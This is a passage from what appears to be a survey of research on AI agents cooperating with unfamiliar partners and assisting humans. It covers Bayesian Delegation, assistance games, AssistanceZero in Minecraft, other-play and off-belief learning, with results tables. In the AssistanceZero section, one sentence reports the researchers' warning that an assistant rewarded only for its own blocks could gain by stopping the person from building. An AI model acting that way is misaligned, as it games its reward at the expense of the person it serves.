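1. **List the allocations.** The agent lists every way of assigning the cooks to the subtasks that are ready to start. If two cooks could chop the tomato or the lettuce, there are four allocations: two ways of taking one each, both cooks on the tomato, and both on the lettuce.
2. **Set the prior.** The agent favours allocations whose subtasks would be quick. It estimates V, the cost of finishing each subtask from the current position, and makes an allocation's prior proportional to the sum of 1/V over the subtasks in it. It resets the prior whenever a subtask becomes available or someone completes one.
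3. **Update on what the cooks did.** For each allocation, the agent calculates how probable every cook's latest action would be if that cook were doing the assigned subtask. It uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.3, multiplies the result into its belief, and rescales.
4. **Choose a job.** The agent picks the most probable allocation and takes the job that this allocation assigns to it.
5. **Choose an action.** If the cooks have different jobs, the agent predicts its partner's movements and plans around them. If they share a job, it plans as though a single controller moved both cooks, and then carries out its own part.

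Step 5 lets agents discover that they can pass food across a counter without being programmed to do so. Each agent also infers its own job, using only the history that both cooks can see. Two such agents make much the same calculation from the same evidence, so they tend to settle on the same division of labour without talking.

Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four simpler agents. "Greedy" takes whichever job it can finish soonest and ignores its partner. "Divide and Conquer" infers what its partner is doing but never considers sharing a job. "Fixed Beliefs" starts with the same prior as Bayesian Delegation but never updates it. "Uniform Priors" updates its beliefs but starts with all allocations equally likely. The table gives the average number of time steps per game over the nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, so lower is better.

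| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a Greedy partner | Average with the four other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 58.9 | 48.3 |
| Uniform Priors | 50.4 | 60.7 | 48.8 |
| Fixed Beliefs | 37.6 | 63.3 | 50.0 |
| Divide and Conquer | 71.6 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 71.1 | 63.4 |

Bayesian Delegation does best in every column, but most of its advantage with unfamiliar partners does not come from updating its beliefs. The largest difference is between the three agents that can share a job and the two that can't. Compared with Fixed Beliefs, updating saves about 4 steps with a Greedy partner and fewer than 2 on average, and each average has a standard error of about 0.8. Updating helped most with the mixed salad in the divided kitchen, where neither cook could do everything and both had to assemble the ingredients in the same order. Agents that didn't update could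 get stuck there, each holding something the other needed.

These partners were unfamiliar only in a limited sense, because all five types of agent choose from the same list of subtasks. Bayesian Delegation therefore had a hypothesis for whatever the partner was doing, but it might not have one for what a person does.

Wang and colleagues compared the method's beliefs with human ones. They showed 45 people six scenes of two cooks at work and asked them at several points in each scene what each cook was doing. Bayesian Delegation's beliefs correlated better with the average answer than any of the four simpler agents' beliefs did. Wang and colleagues chose the value of β to fit these same answers, but the method learned nothing else from human data. One adjustable number can't account for much of the match, although it makes the comparison slightly less independent.

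In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) built a planning agent for another Overcooked-like game and tested it with people. One version of the agent inferred its partner's subtask by Bayes' rule. If both were after the same subtask and the partner was closer, the agent left it to the partner and found another. Of the 111 participants, 27 played with a version that ignored its partner, 28 played with the version that made inferences, and the rest played in pairs with each other.

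Teams with the inferring agent scored about 122 points more per kitchen (95 per cent confidence interval 70 to 174), a little less than the 150-point maximum for one promptly served soup. The benefit was largest in kitchens where the jobs were far apart and a wasted trip took longer. Neither version of the agent had any training. Pairs of humans still scored highest, and the only other artificial agent tested ignored its partner, so the experiment shows that some inference is better than none but not that it is better than robust training. Lim and colleagues also point out that an agent trained by reinforcement learning might discover new strategies, such as leaving ingredients on a counter for its partner, which their agent could not do.

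### The cost of considering every possibility

The main practical objection to these systems is that someone has to specify what the partner might be doing. For Bayesian Delegation, the designers described the basic kitchen operations, such as taking a tomato to a knife, and the conditions each requires. A search then found which operations could form part of each recipe. If a cook stops to wipe a counter, which is not one of these operations, the agent must still divide all of its probability among the operations on its list.

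The number of possible allocations also grows quickly with the number of cooks. With ten available subtasks, two cooks give 100 allocations and four give 10,000. The agent needs a planner to compute what a sensible cook would do in each subtask, and must rerun it as the situation changes.

In *Resonating Minds*, Pöppel, Kahl and Kopp (2021) timed the published code for Bayesian Delegation. With its standard settings, each agent took about 28 seconds to choose an action, and a game of about 37 steps lasted more than 35 minutes. Newer computers are faster, but a person moves several times a second, so the agent would have to be about a hundred times faster to keep up.

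Pöppel and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, planning less. The standard planner simulates up to 100 possible futures of up to 75 steps each. They cut this to two futures of ten steps, and then to one future of one step. They also tested their own system, a form of hierarchical active inference. It has one layer of beliefs about which dish to make and another about what to do next, such as getting a plate. It continually adjusts both layers to fit the orders, the state of the kitchen and the partner's behaviour. All the agents worked with copies of themselves.

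| Agent | Games completed | Average steps | Seconds per step, both cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation, standard planning | 92% | 36.5 | 55.9 |
| Bayesian Delegation, two futures of ten steps | 86% | 51.0 | 1.29 |
| Bayesian Delegation, one future of one step | 53% | 77.1 | 0.27 |
| Active inference, best settings | 89% | 60.8 | 0.02 |
| Active inference, ignoring the partner | 76% | 71.4 | 0.02 |

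Most of the computation in the first row yields only a modest improvement. With two short futures, Bayesian Delegation runs more than 40 times faster and still completes 86 per cent of games, though it takes about 15 more steps. The active inference agent is faster still because it does not calculate the value of every action its partner might take. For each possible intention, it works out the one action it would take itself and assumes that a partner with that intention would do the same nine times out of ten. This shortcut works best when the partner behaves like the agent, as it always did in this test.

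The 89 per cent figure is also somewhat inflated. Each agent has a setting for how strongly its own intentions shift towards those it infers in its partner. Pöppel and colleagues tried every combination of settings, in steps of 0.1, and reported the best pair for each kitchen and recipe. An agent meeting a stranger would have to choose its setting in advance.

When both cooks knew the orders, copying a partner's intention made little difference in most kitchens. It was much more useful in a version of the soup game where only one cook could see what the customers had ordered. The other cook could infer the order from its partner's behaviour, and in four kitchens out of five the team recovered most of the points it had lost. Teams scored best when the informed cook largely ignored its partner and the uninformed one followed. When both cooks followed strongly, scores fell, and some pairs failed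 to complete a single order.

### Letting language narrow the possibilities

A partner who can speak gives the agent more evidence than movement alone. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of an assistance game in which a simulated person asks an assistant for help without naming the goal. In one of its two test environments, the person wants one of four gems, which may be behind locked doors. The person might say, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys on the floor.

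The system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a plan for both themselves and the assistant. For each gem the person might want, it works out such a plan and calculates how well the plan explains the person's movements. It then uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with that plan would be to make the person's request. CLIPS multiplies these probabilities to form a belief about which gem the person wants, then chooses the assistant's action with the lowest expected cost under that belief. If two keys fit the request but only one helps reach the likely gems, the assistant fetches that one.

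Given both the instruction and the person's movements, CLIPS assigned the true goal an average probability of 0.74 over 30 problems. The average was 0.55 with the instruction alone and 0.31 with the movements alone, compared with 0.25 for a random guess among four gems. Inference from movements did badly partly because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues varied how much the movements revealed, and in some problems the person hadn't moved at all. Still, the result suggests that relying on silent observation is risky, since people often ask for help before their actions have made their goal clear. The assistant that used only movements also needed plans 1.68 times as long to reach the goal. When 100 people judged the same problems, their average ratings correlated at 0.93 with CLIPS's estimates.

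Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also identify a problem that arises when an assistant treats its own actions as evidence about the shared plan. If it has stood still so far, it may conclude that the person must want something that requires no help, and keep standing still. CLIPS avoids this by updating only on the person's actions. Bayesian Delegation also updates on the agent's own actions, which helps two copies of the same agent agree but is riskier when the agent is supposed to serve someone else's goal.

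CLIPS saves time by planning only around the current situation and reusing earlier estimates, instead of working out the value of every action in every possible state. But in these tests it still considered every possible goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this becomes impractical as the number of possible goals, plans and commands grows. They suggest keeping a limited sample of hypotheses and spending most of the computation on the most likely ones.

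### Getting the hypotheses from a language model

More recent systems use language models to decide what belongs on the list of possibilities. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about what someone in a given scene believes or wants. A language model proposes a few hypotheses suited to the question and the scene, so nobody has to write them out beforehand. The system then drops those that fit poorly and uses Bayesian inference to weigh the rest.

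Language models can replace the planner too. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model's estimate of how likely an action is, given a goal and a belief, in place of the probability a planner would calculate. A simpler system could just ask the language model what the person wants. But *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) notes that neural networks may pass such tests by using shortcuts, which is one argument for keeping the Bayesian calculation. With explicit hypotheses, a designer can at least see which explanations the system considered and how it weighed them.

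These methods deal with the hand-written list better than with the delay, since consulting a large language model at every step is also slow. One response is to use the language model only for the agent's own planning and to track the partner with a method that needs less computation. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, but it tests the partner's moves against a fixed library of skills, which brings back the fixed list.

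Another response is to do the reasoning before the game starts. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write two sets of if-then rules, one to predict what the partner will do and one to choose the agent's action based on that prediction. The agent then plays by these rules without querying the language model. This cut the number of queries by 77.7 per cent and the delay during play by 97.1 per cent. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the system averaged about 117 points with unfamiliar artificial partners, compared with about 107 for ProAgent, which queries a language model as it plays.

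The rules are faster, but they lose some of the original appeal of inference. They give a single prediction instead of a spread of probabilities, so the agent can't tell a near-certainty from a guess. The language model also improves the rules by having the agent play trial games and rewriting the branches that caused trouble. This brings back a training phase, and the rules may reflect the habits of the partners the agent practised with.

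## Inferring what a person wants overall

In most of the systems described so far, the agent knew what the team was trying to make and only had to work out who was doing which job. An assistant in someone's home usually starts with less information, and may not know which soup the person wants or whether they want soup at all. Some researchers argue that a helpful agent should treat the person's objective as unknown and learn about it while acting on the person's behalf.

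Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) see two flaws in the simpler plan of having a robot watch a person, infer their reward function with IRL and then maximise it. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who makes coffee every morning will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective the person's reward. The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person behaves as they would if the robot weren't there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the steam button does.

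### The assistance game

The formal version of this idea is the assistance game, which has seven parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, which both players can see;
- A_H and A_R, the actions available to the human and to the robot;
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the next state is s′;
- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, one of which, θ, describes what this person wants;
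- r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players;
- P₀(s, θ), the probability of each starting state and parameter, which both players know;
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and value of θ, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. The robot's policy can use only the history of states and actions. The aim is again to maximise the expected joint return, with later rewards discounted by γ, but the expectation now also averages over the possible values of θ.

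Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, had already described a version with a finite list of goals and players who take turns. They treat the person as part of the environment, who follows some policy, good or bad, that the assistant plans around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the person as a second decision-maker, who has a reason to teach. The reward function has no term for teaching or learning, but both help because the two players get more reward once the robot knows θ.

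One of their examples shows how teaching changes a person's behaviour. A person wants some mix of paperclips and staples, with each paperclip worth θ and each staple worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. The robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Counting both the person's and the robot's items, the total is 92(1 − θ) if the person starts with two staples, 92θ with two paperclips, and 51 with one of each. The person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

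This works only if the robot reads the demonstration as the person intends. The best pair of policies in an assistance game is what the two players would follow if they could coordinate perfectly before the human saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players this way is clearly infeasible, and they leave the choice between several equally good pairs to future work. The players therefore still need a shared convention, because a way of teaching can be as arbitrary as a Hanabi hint. The assistance game defines what it would mean to help a stranger well, but solving it for both players at once produces a robot policy meant for a partner who has learned the matching human policy.

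### Fixing the human's policy

Practical systems usually avoid this by choosing a model of how people behave, π_H(a_H | s, θ), and looking for the robot's best response to it. The game then becomes a problem for a single agent with a hidden state, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit this result to a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. The conversion has four steps:

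1. Combine the world and the person's objective into one state, (s, θ). The robot sees s but not θ, and θ never changes.
2. Treat the person as part of how the world changes. If the robot takes action a_R, the probability of reaching s′ is the sum of π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) over all the actions the person might take.
3. Average the reward over the person's possible actions in the same way.
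4. Treat each action the person takes as an observation. The robot uses it to update its belief about θ as in inverse planning, with π_H supplying the likelihood.

The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account what it may learn later.

Even this simpler problem can be extremely hard. Fern and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, which means that no efficient solution is known. But their proof relies on a contrived case in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They also study an easier case, in which the person does well alone, accepts useful help and loses nothing if the help isn't useful. An assistant that considers only the next step then does nearly as well as one that knows the goal, and the shortfall grows at most with the logarithm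 of the number of goals.

Fixing the human's policy also ignores how the robot's beliefs affect what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that a person's best policy generally depends on the robot's current beliefs, as well as on the state s and θ. Someone who can see that the robot has understood has no more reason to demonstrate, but a model that depends only on s and θ will predict the same behaviour whether or not the robot has understood.

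### Asking, waiting and accepting correction

An agent that maximises expected reward under uncertainty will help in several ways, such as asking questions, without needing a separate rule for each. The cook, for example, values one soup at 10 and the other at 4, and goes along with whichever the agent starts. If the agent's better guess is right with probability m, acting on it yields 10m + 4(1 − m) on average. Asking first yields 10 − c, where c is the reward lost by interrupting, provided that the cook answers truthfully. The agent should therefore ask whenever c is less than 6(1 − m). If c is 1, it should ask when it is less than five-sixths sure, and otherwise start the soup it thinks the cook prefers.

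Waiting works in the same way, since a person about to reach for an ingredient will soon reveal the answer, but it delays the help. *MindZero* (2026) describes this trade-off in a task where an assistant helps someone put two coloured blocks together. Late help saves little time, but an assistant that helps towards the wrong goal can lose a lot when it has to change course.

The agent can also plan to ask later and do something useful in the meantime. In an example Shah gave on the podcast TalkRL, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to get home, asks her about the filling and finishes the pie. A system with one module that learns the reward and another that acts on it cannot form this plan, because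 the acting module cannot plan around learning more later. Shah described such systems as a special case of assistance in which all the communication happens before any of the work.

Corrections are more evidence about θ. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that the person wants onion soup rather than tomato and puts an onion in the pot, and the person takes it out. If people remove an unwanted ingredient nine times in ten but a wanted one only one time in twenty, the odds go from 4 to 1 in favour of onion to 4.5 to 1 in favour of tomato. The agent would now expect to lose reward by putting the onion back. An agent that started out certain about onion soup would treat the removal as a mistake and carry on. Accepting correction therefore depends on real uncertainty about the objective and a reasonable model of how people correct others.

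All of this assumes the person knows θ. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) points out that inference can fail when people are still learning what they want, and studies a robot that helps someone in that position. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) handles unknown biases by having the assistant keep a belief about both the person's biases and their reward.

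### Eight recipes

Early tests of these ideas used only a handful of possible goals. Fern and colleagues built a simulated kitchen with six ingredients on two shelves and eight recipes, and asked 12 computer science students to cook in it. The assistant could open doors, fetch ingredients, mix and heat, but it couldn't see which recipe the student was following. The designers did not let the assistant pour ingredients into the bowl, because nobody could undo that.

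Two assistants used different methods to choose when to help. One tended to hold back until it was nearly certain of the recipe, and it reduced the students' actions by 54 per cent, relative to the number needed to cook the same dishes alone. The other simulated the consequences of each action and stepped in sooner, and it reduced the students' actions by 64 per cent. Waiting for near-certainty was too cautious in this kitchen, where many of the early steps could contribute to several dishes.

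In a second task, the same students walked through a grid of closed doors to collect wood, food or gold, while an assistant tried to open the right door ahead of them. Some students always took the same route to a goal, whatever the assistant did. The assistant first assumed that people were approximately Boltzmann-rational, then adjusted its model of the user's policy after each trip, which let it learn consistent choices between equally good routes. Such an assistant can learn someone's habits while inferring their goal, and use both to predict their next move.

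### A building site in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues set out to show that assistance games could work with far more goals. Their task uses a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. They build a house together, but only the person can see the blueprint. When either of them places or breaks a block, the team gains a point if the structure gets closer to the blueprint and loses one if it gets further away.

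The houses come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked. The assistant trains on one set of houses and is tested on another. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰, compared with fewer than 20 in previous assistance games. Some jobs require little knowledge of the goal. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it. Other jobs, such as adding the final decorations, need specific information.

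Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used model-free method that makes actions more likely if they led to higher reward than expected. PPO can easily learn to build a house when it sees the blueprint. They trained and tested the assistants with a program that imitated human builders. The table shows averages over 1,000 games. The last column can be close to zero either because the assistant did nothing or because its mistakes cancelled out its useful work.

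| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| As above, rewarded only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| As above, with extra training in choosing block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
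| AssistanceZero without search during play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think that PPO fails because it has to learn what the person is building and how to respond at the same time, from a single noisy signal. The shared reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's. A sensible guess about the house will sometimes be wrong and lose a point, and a game can last 1,500 steps. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that touching blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing.

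Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks removes some of the noise but changes the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaZero knows the rules, so it can work out the position after any move and who has won at the end. An assistant knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks will earn points. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network that reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

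- The policy head gives the probability of choosing each action.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward parameter head gives, for each location, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human action head gives the probability of each action the person might take next.

With the third head, nobody has to list the possible goals. Ten probabilities at each location can describe a belief about an enormous number of houses. These probabilities ignore how blocks depend on one another, but they are enough to estimate the reward because the score counts each block separately.

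To choose an action, the program runs many short simulations:

1. Starting from the current history, it picks an assistant action with a high estimated value. It gives extra weight to actions that the policy head favours and that it has rarely tried so far.
2. It draws a human action from the predictions of the human action head.
3. It works out the resulting state and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses it considers possible, weighted by their probability.
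4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation it hasn't yet simulated. The value head estimates how much reward would follow, and the program uses this to update its estimates for the actions that led there.
5. After all the simulations, it favours the action it has tried most often.

The network makes new predictions about the house after each simulated human action, so the search can in principle account for what the assistant would learn by waiting. AssistanceZero runs 100 simulations per action in training and 20 in tests, about the most an older graphics card can run in real time.

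During training, the policy head learns to match the search's choices, and the value head learns to match the rewards that followed. The other two heads learn from the true blueprint and from what the simulated person did. In a smaller test, the assistant's share of the house fell from about 25 per cent to zero when it had no memory, because it could no longer collect evidence over time.

The results fit the explanation for PPO's failure but don't prove it. When Laidlaw and colleagues gave PPO the extra task of predicting the house, the share built by its best version dropped from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent, so prediction doesn't help enough unless the agent uses it to choose actions. But AssistanceZero differs from PPO in both search and prediction, and because the search can't run without the predictions, the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

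The last row of the table shows the assistant with search turned off. It chooses actions using the policy head alone, without its predictions about the house or the person, yet it performs as well as it does with search. By the definition used earlier, it has no explicit partner model during play. It learned to help partly through explicit inference, but it no longer needed that inference to choose its actions.

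### Choosing a simulated person

The assistant can only be as good as the human model it trains with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight of them. Their data came from five people playing 18 games, half alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. Two of the models, trained with PPO and AlphaZero, only maximised reward. Three imitated the recorded players, using the solo games, the assisted games or both. The other three used piKL, which starts from the actions an imitation model predicts and searches for similar ones that would earn more reward.

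The table shows one imitation model and one piKL model, both trained on all 18 games. Prediction error measures how poorly each model predicted the moves of people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
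| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward maximisers build much faster than people and predict them badly. This counts against assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational, since the PPO model was meant to approximate that assumption. The imitator predicts individual moves best, but its small errors accumulate and lead it into situations the recorded players never reached, so it builds too slowly. The piKL model predicts moves almost as well and builds at nearly the human rate. Giving the imitator a memory also helped, because people's next moves depended on more than the current state of the house, contrary to the assumption in the formal model.

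Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight. The piKL models generally produced the best assistants and the reward maximisers produced the worst, so the researchers chose the piKL model in the table for the remaining experiments. With that model as the partner, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179.

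Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants based on imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next move without seeing the blueprint and made that move itself when confident, much as autocomplete does. The second started from the first and also learned to copy the experienced player who had assisted in the recorded games. Each built less than 3 per cent of the house, even though the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the second one.

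### Sixteen people and four ways to build a house

In the final test, 16 people each had a different house to build. They built it once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the second imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human who couldn't see the blueprint. The order varied between participants because people get faster with repetition, and nobody told them which assistant they were working with.

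Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4 on average on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert (90 per cent confidence intervals). They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had put several blocks in the wrong place and the person broke one or two of them, it would break the others, although nobody had programmed it to do this.

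These results are good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from a stranger's actions and use it to help. But every goal was a house from the same collection that supplied the training examples. Although the assistant had never seen these particular houses, it had learned what houses generally look like, so the study doesn't show how it would respond to someone building something else, such as a bridge. The participants were also copying a blueprint the experimenters had given them, so the assistant had to infer an assigned goal rather than a personal preference. The goal also never changed partway through.

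AssistanceZero's human model was based on recordings of people doing the same task. Some of its success may therefore come from good data about builders, which designers won't have for every job. The imitation assistant that AssistanceZero beat had only nine games of expert help to copy.

The study's most important omission for choosing between inference and robust training is an agent trained with a population of partners. The PPO assistants trained with a single human model and never worked with the participants. An agent trained with many different simulated builders might also learn to read a person's early moves, or it might run into the same noise and learn to do nothing. AssistanceZero beat imitation with real people and PPO in simulation, but neither result shows which would happen.

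### Goals that nobody has listed

Later work has tried to go beyond one familiar kind of goal, mostly by using conversation. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes possible goals after each round of dialogue and drops those that no longer fit. It then compares the remaining sets of goals in pairs, judging which is more likely given what the person has said, and the system uses the win rates to decide which set to act on. This allows for goals the designers never thought of, but the ranking now relies on the language model's judgement about people. A more radical alternative, known as empowerment, is for the assistant to stop inferring goals and instead increase the person's control over what happens next.

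Language models have also changed how assistants learn to ask questions. *Assistance with Large Language Models* describes an early system based on GPT-3 that answered clear questions directly and asked for clarification when a question was vague. It learned by imitating examples, so it did not weigh how useful the user's answer would be. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to the original theory. It treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the user's intent is hidden, and the assistant asks a question when the expected benefit justifies it. In its tests, the assistant's model of the user differs from the simulated user. This is fairer than giving the assistant an exact model, because no assistant has a perfect model of a real stranger.

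On the theoretical side, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly, where only the human can see the hidden state. It gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting, and measures performance by how far the total reward falls short of what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. The guarantee covers the total over many rounds, so it is little help in predicting how well the assistant will do the first time it meets someone.

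## Removing arbitrary conventions from self-play

Robust training is meant to let agents cooperate without inferring a partner's goals. If unfamiliar partners fail together because of arbitrary habits, designers can change the training so that those habits never form. Two agents without such habits would not misread each other, so neither would need a model of its partner. The earliest methods of this kind keep self-play but change what the agent practises with or how it interprets its partner's moves.

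### The lever game

Hu and colleagues explain the idea with a game for two strangers. Each pulls one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels that both players know, so each can only pick at random, and they match one time in ten.

Now suppose that one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1. Agents trained by self-play avoid it, because two copies that train together can settle on any of the other nine and earn the full point. Agents from separate runs may settle on different levers, so they match only about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one that two strangers can both pick out from the rules alone. If both choose it, they always earn 0.9, far more than strangers could earn when all the levers paid the same.

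This works only if the partner reasons the same way. With a self-play agent, choosing the 0.9 lever earns nothing, while choosing randomly among the other nine earns 0.11 on average.

### Other-play

Other-play is a training method that leads agents to the odd lever. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling the states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Shuffling the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Self-play maximises J(π, π). Other-play maximises

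J_OP(π) = E[J(π, φ(π))], with φ drawn at random from the game's symmetries.

Here φ(π) is a copy of the agent with its labels shuffled. Suppose the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and one of the other nine otherwise. The copy also pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q, but the shuffle makes its choice among the other nine random. Both pull the 0.9 lever with probability q². Both pull one of the nine with probability (1 − q)², and then match one time in nine. The objective is therefore

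J_OP = 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This equals 0.11 when q is 0 and 0.9 when q is 1, and it never exceeds 0.9 in between, so the best policy always pulls the odd lever.

Hanabi's rules treat the five colours alike, so the colours can be relabelled in 120 ways. During training, each player sees the cards through its own random recolouring, so one player's red may be the other's blue. This breaks a code in which a red hint means "discard your first card", because the partner may see a different colour. Ranks are not interchangeable because the 1s must be played first, so agents can still build codes out of rank hints.

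Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network size and random seed. In two of the methods, the agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The table shows average scores out of 25.

| Training | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
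| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play barely reduces performance with a familiar partner and improves it a great deal with an unfamiliar one. But the extra task alone helped slightly more than other-play, so colour codes were only part of the problem. Recolouring also fails to remove some arbitrary codes. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

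Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about them. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Each agent played the same 20 decks once, and the other-play agent's teams scored higher on 15 and tied on two. Teams lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. These teams kept the points they had scored, although the published rules would have given them zero.

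This is encouraging for a small test, but the agents also differed in some details of their training, so relabelling may not explain the whole gap. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, but it scored much lower with people, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee a good score with people.

### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, took aim at codes of every kind, including those that break no symmetry. If a partner points at a card and says it is green, the card is green whatever the partner had in mind. It is also playable only if both players share a convention that green hints mean "play this". Off-belief learning trains an agent to use the first kind of information and ignore the second:

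1. The designer picks a starting policy, π₀, which usually acts at random.
2. At each turn, the agent works out which hidden cards are possible and how likely each is, as though π₀ had chosen every past action. A random player is equally likely to give a hint whatever cards it privately sees, so a hint reveals only its literal content.
3. The agent estimates the value of each available action on the assumption that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from then on.
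4. Training makes the more valuable actions more likely under π₁, and repeats the process until π₁ settles.

If h is what the agent has observed and τ is a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards, the value of a position is

V(h) = sum over τ of P(τ | h, π₀) × V(τ; π₁).

The probabilities come from one policy and the future rewards from another. Hu and colleagues prove that once the designer fixes how much randomness to allow in the agent's choices, each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, without anyone having to list the game's symmetries.

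The example for this method is a game in which Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob can't. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which loses 5 points, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess, gaining 10 if right and losing 10 if wrong, or stop and gain 0.5. Self-play agents use the light as a code, but half learn that "on" means cat and half that it means dog. With a stranger, they gain 10 or lose 10 about equally often.

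An off-belief agent playing Bob learns nothing from the light, so it stops for 0.5 rather than guessing, which would earn 0 on average. For Alice, the light is therefore worth 0.5, stopping is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. Alice removes the barrier, and every pair of separately trained agents earns 5. An agent that also expected random play in the future would take the 1 point, because a random Bob might guess wrong even after seeing the pet.

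Players can often infer something from a partner's choices without an arbitrary code, and higher levels of the method gradually add this kind of inference back. Level 2 repeats the process with the level 1 policy as π₀. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, a level 2 agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason not to make it. A level 3 agent interprets actions as though a level 2 player had taken them, and so on.

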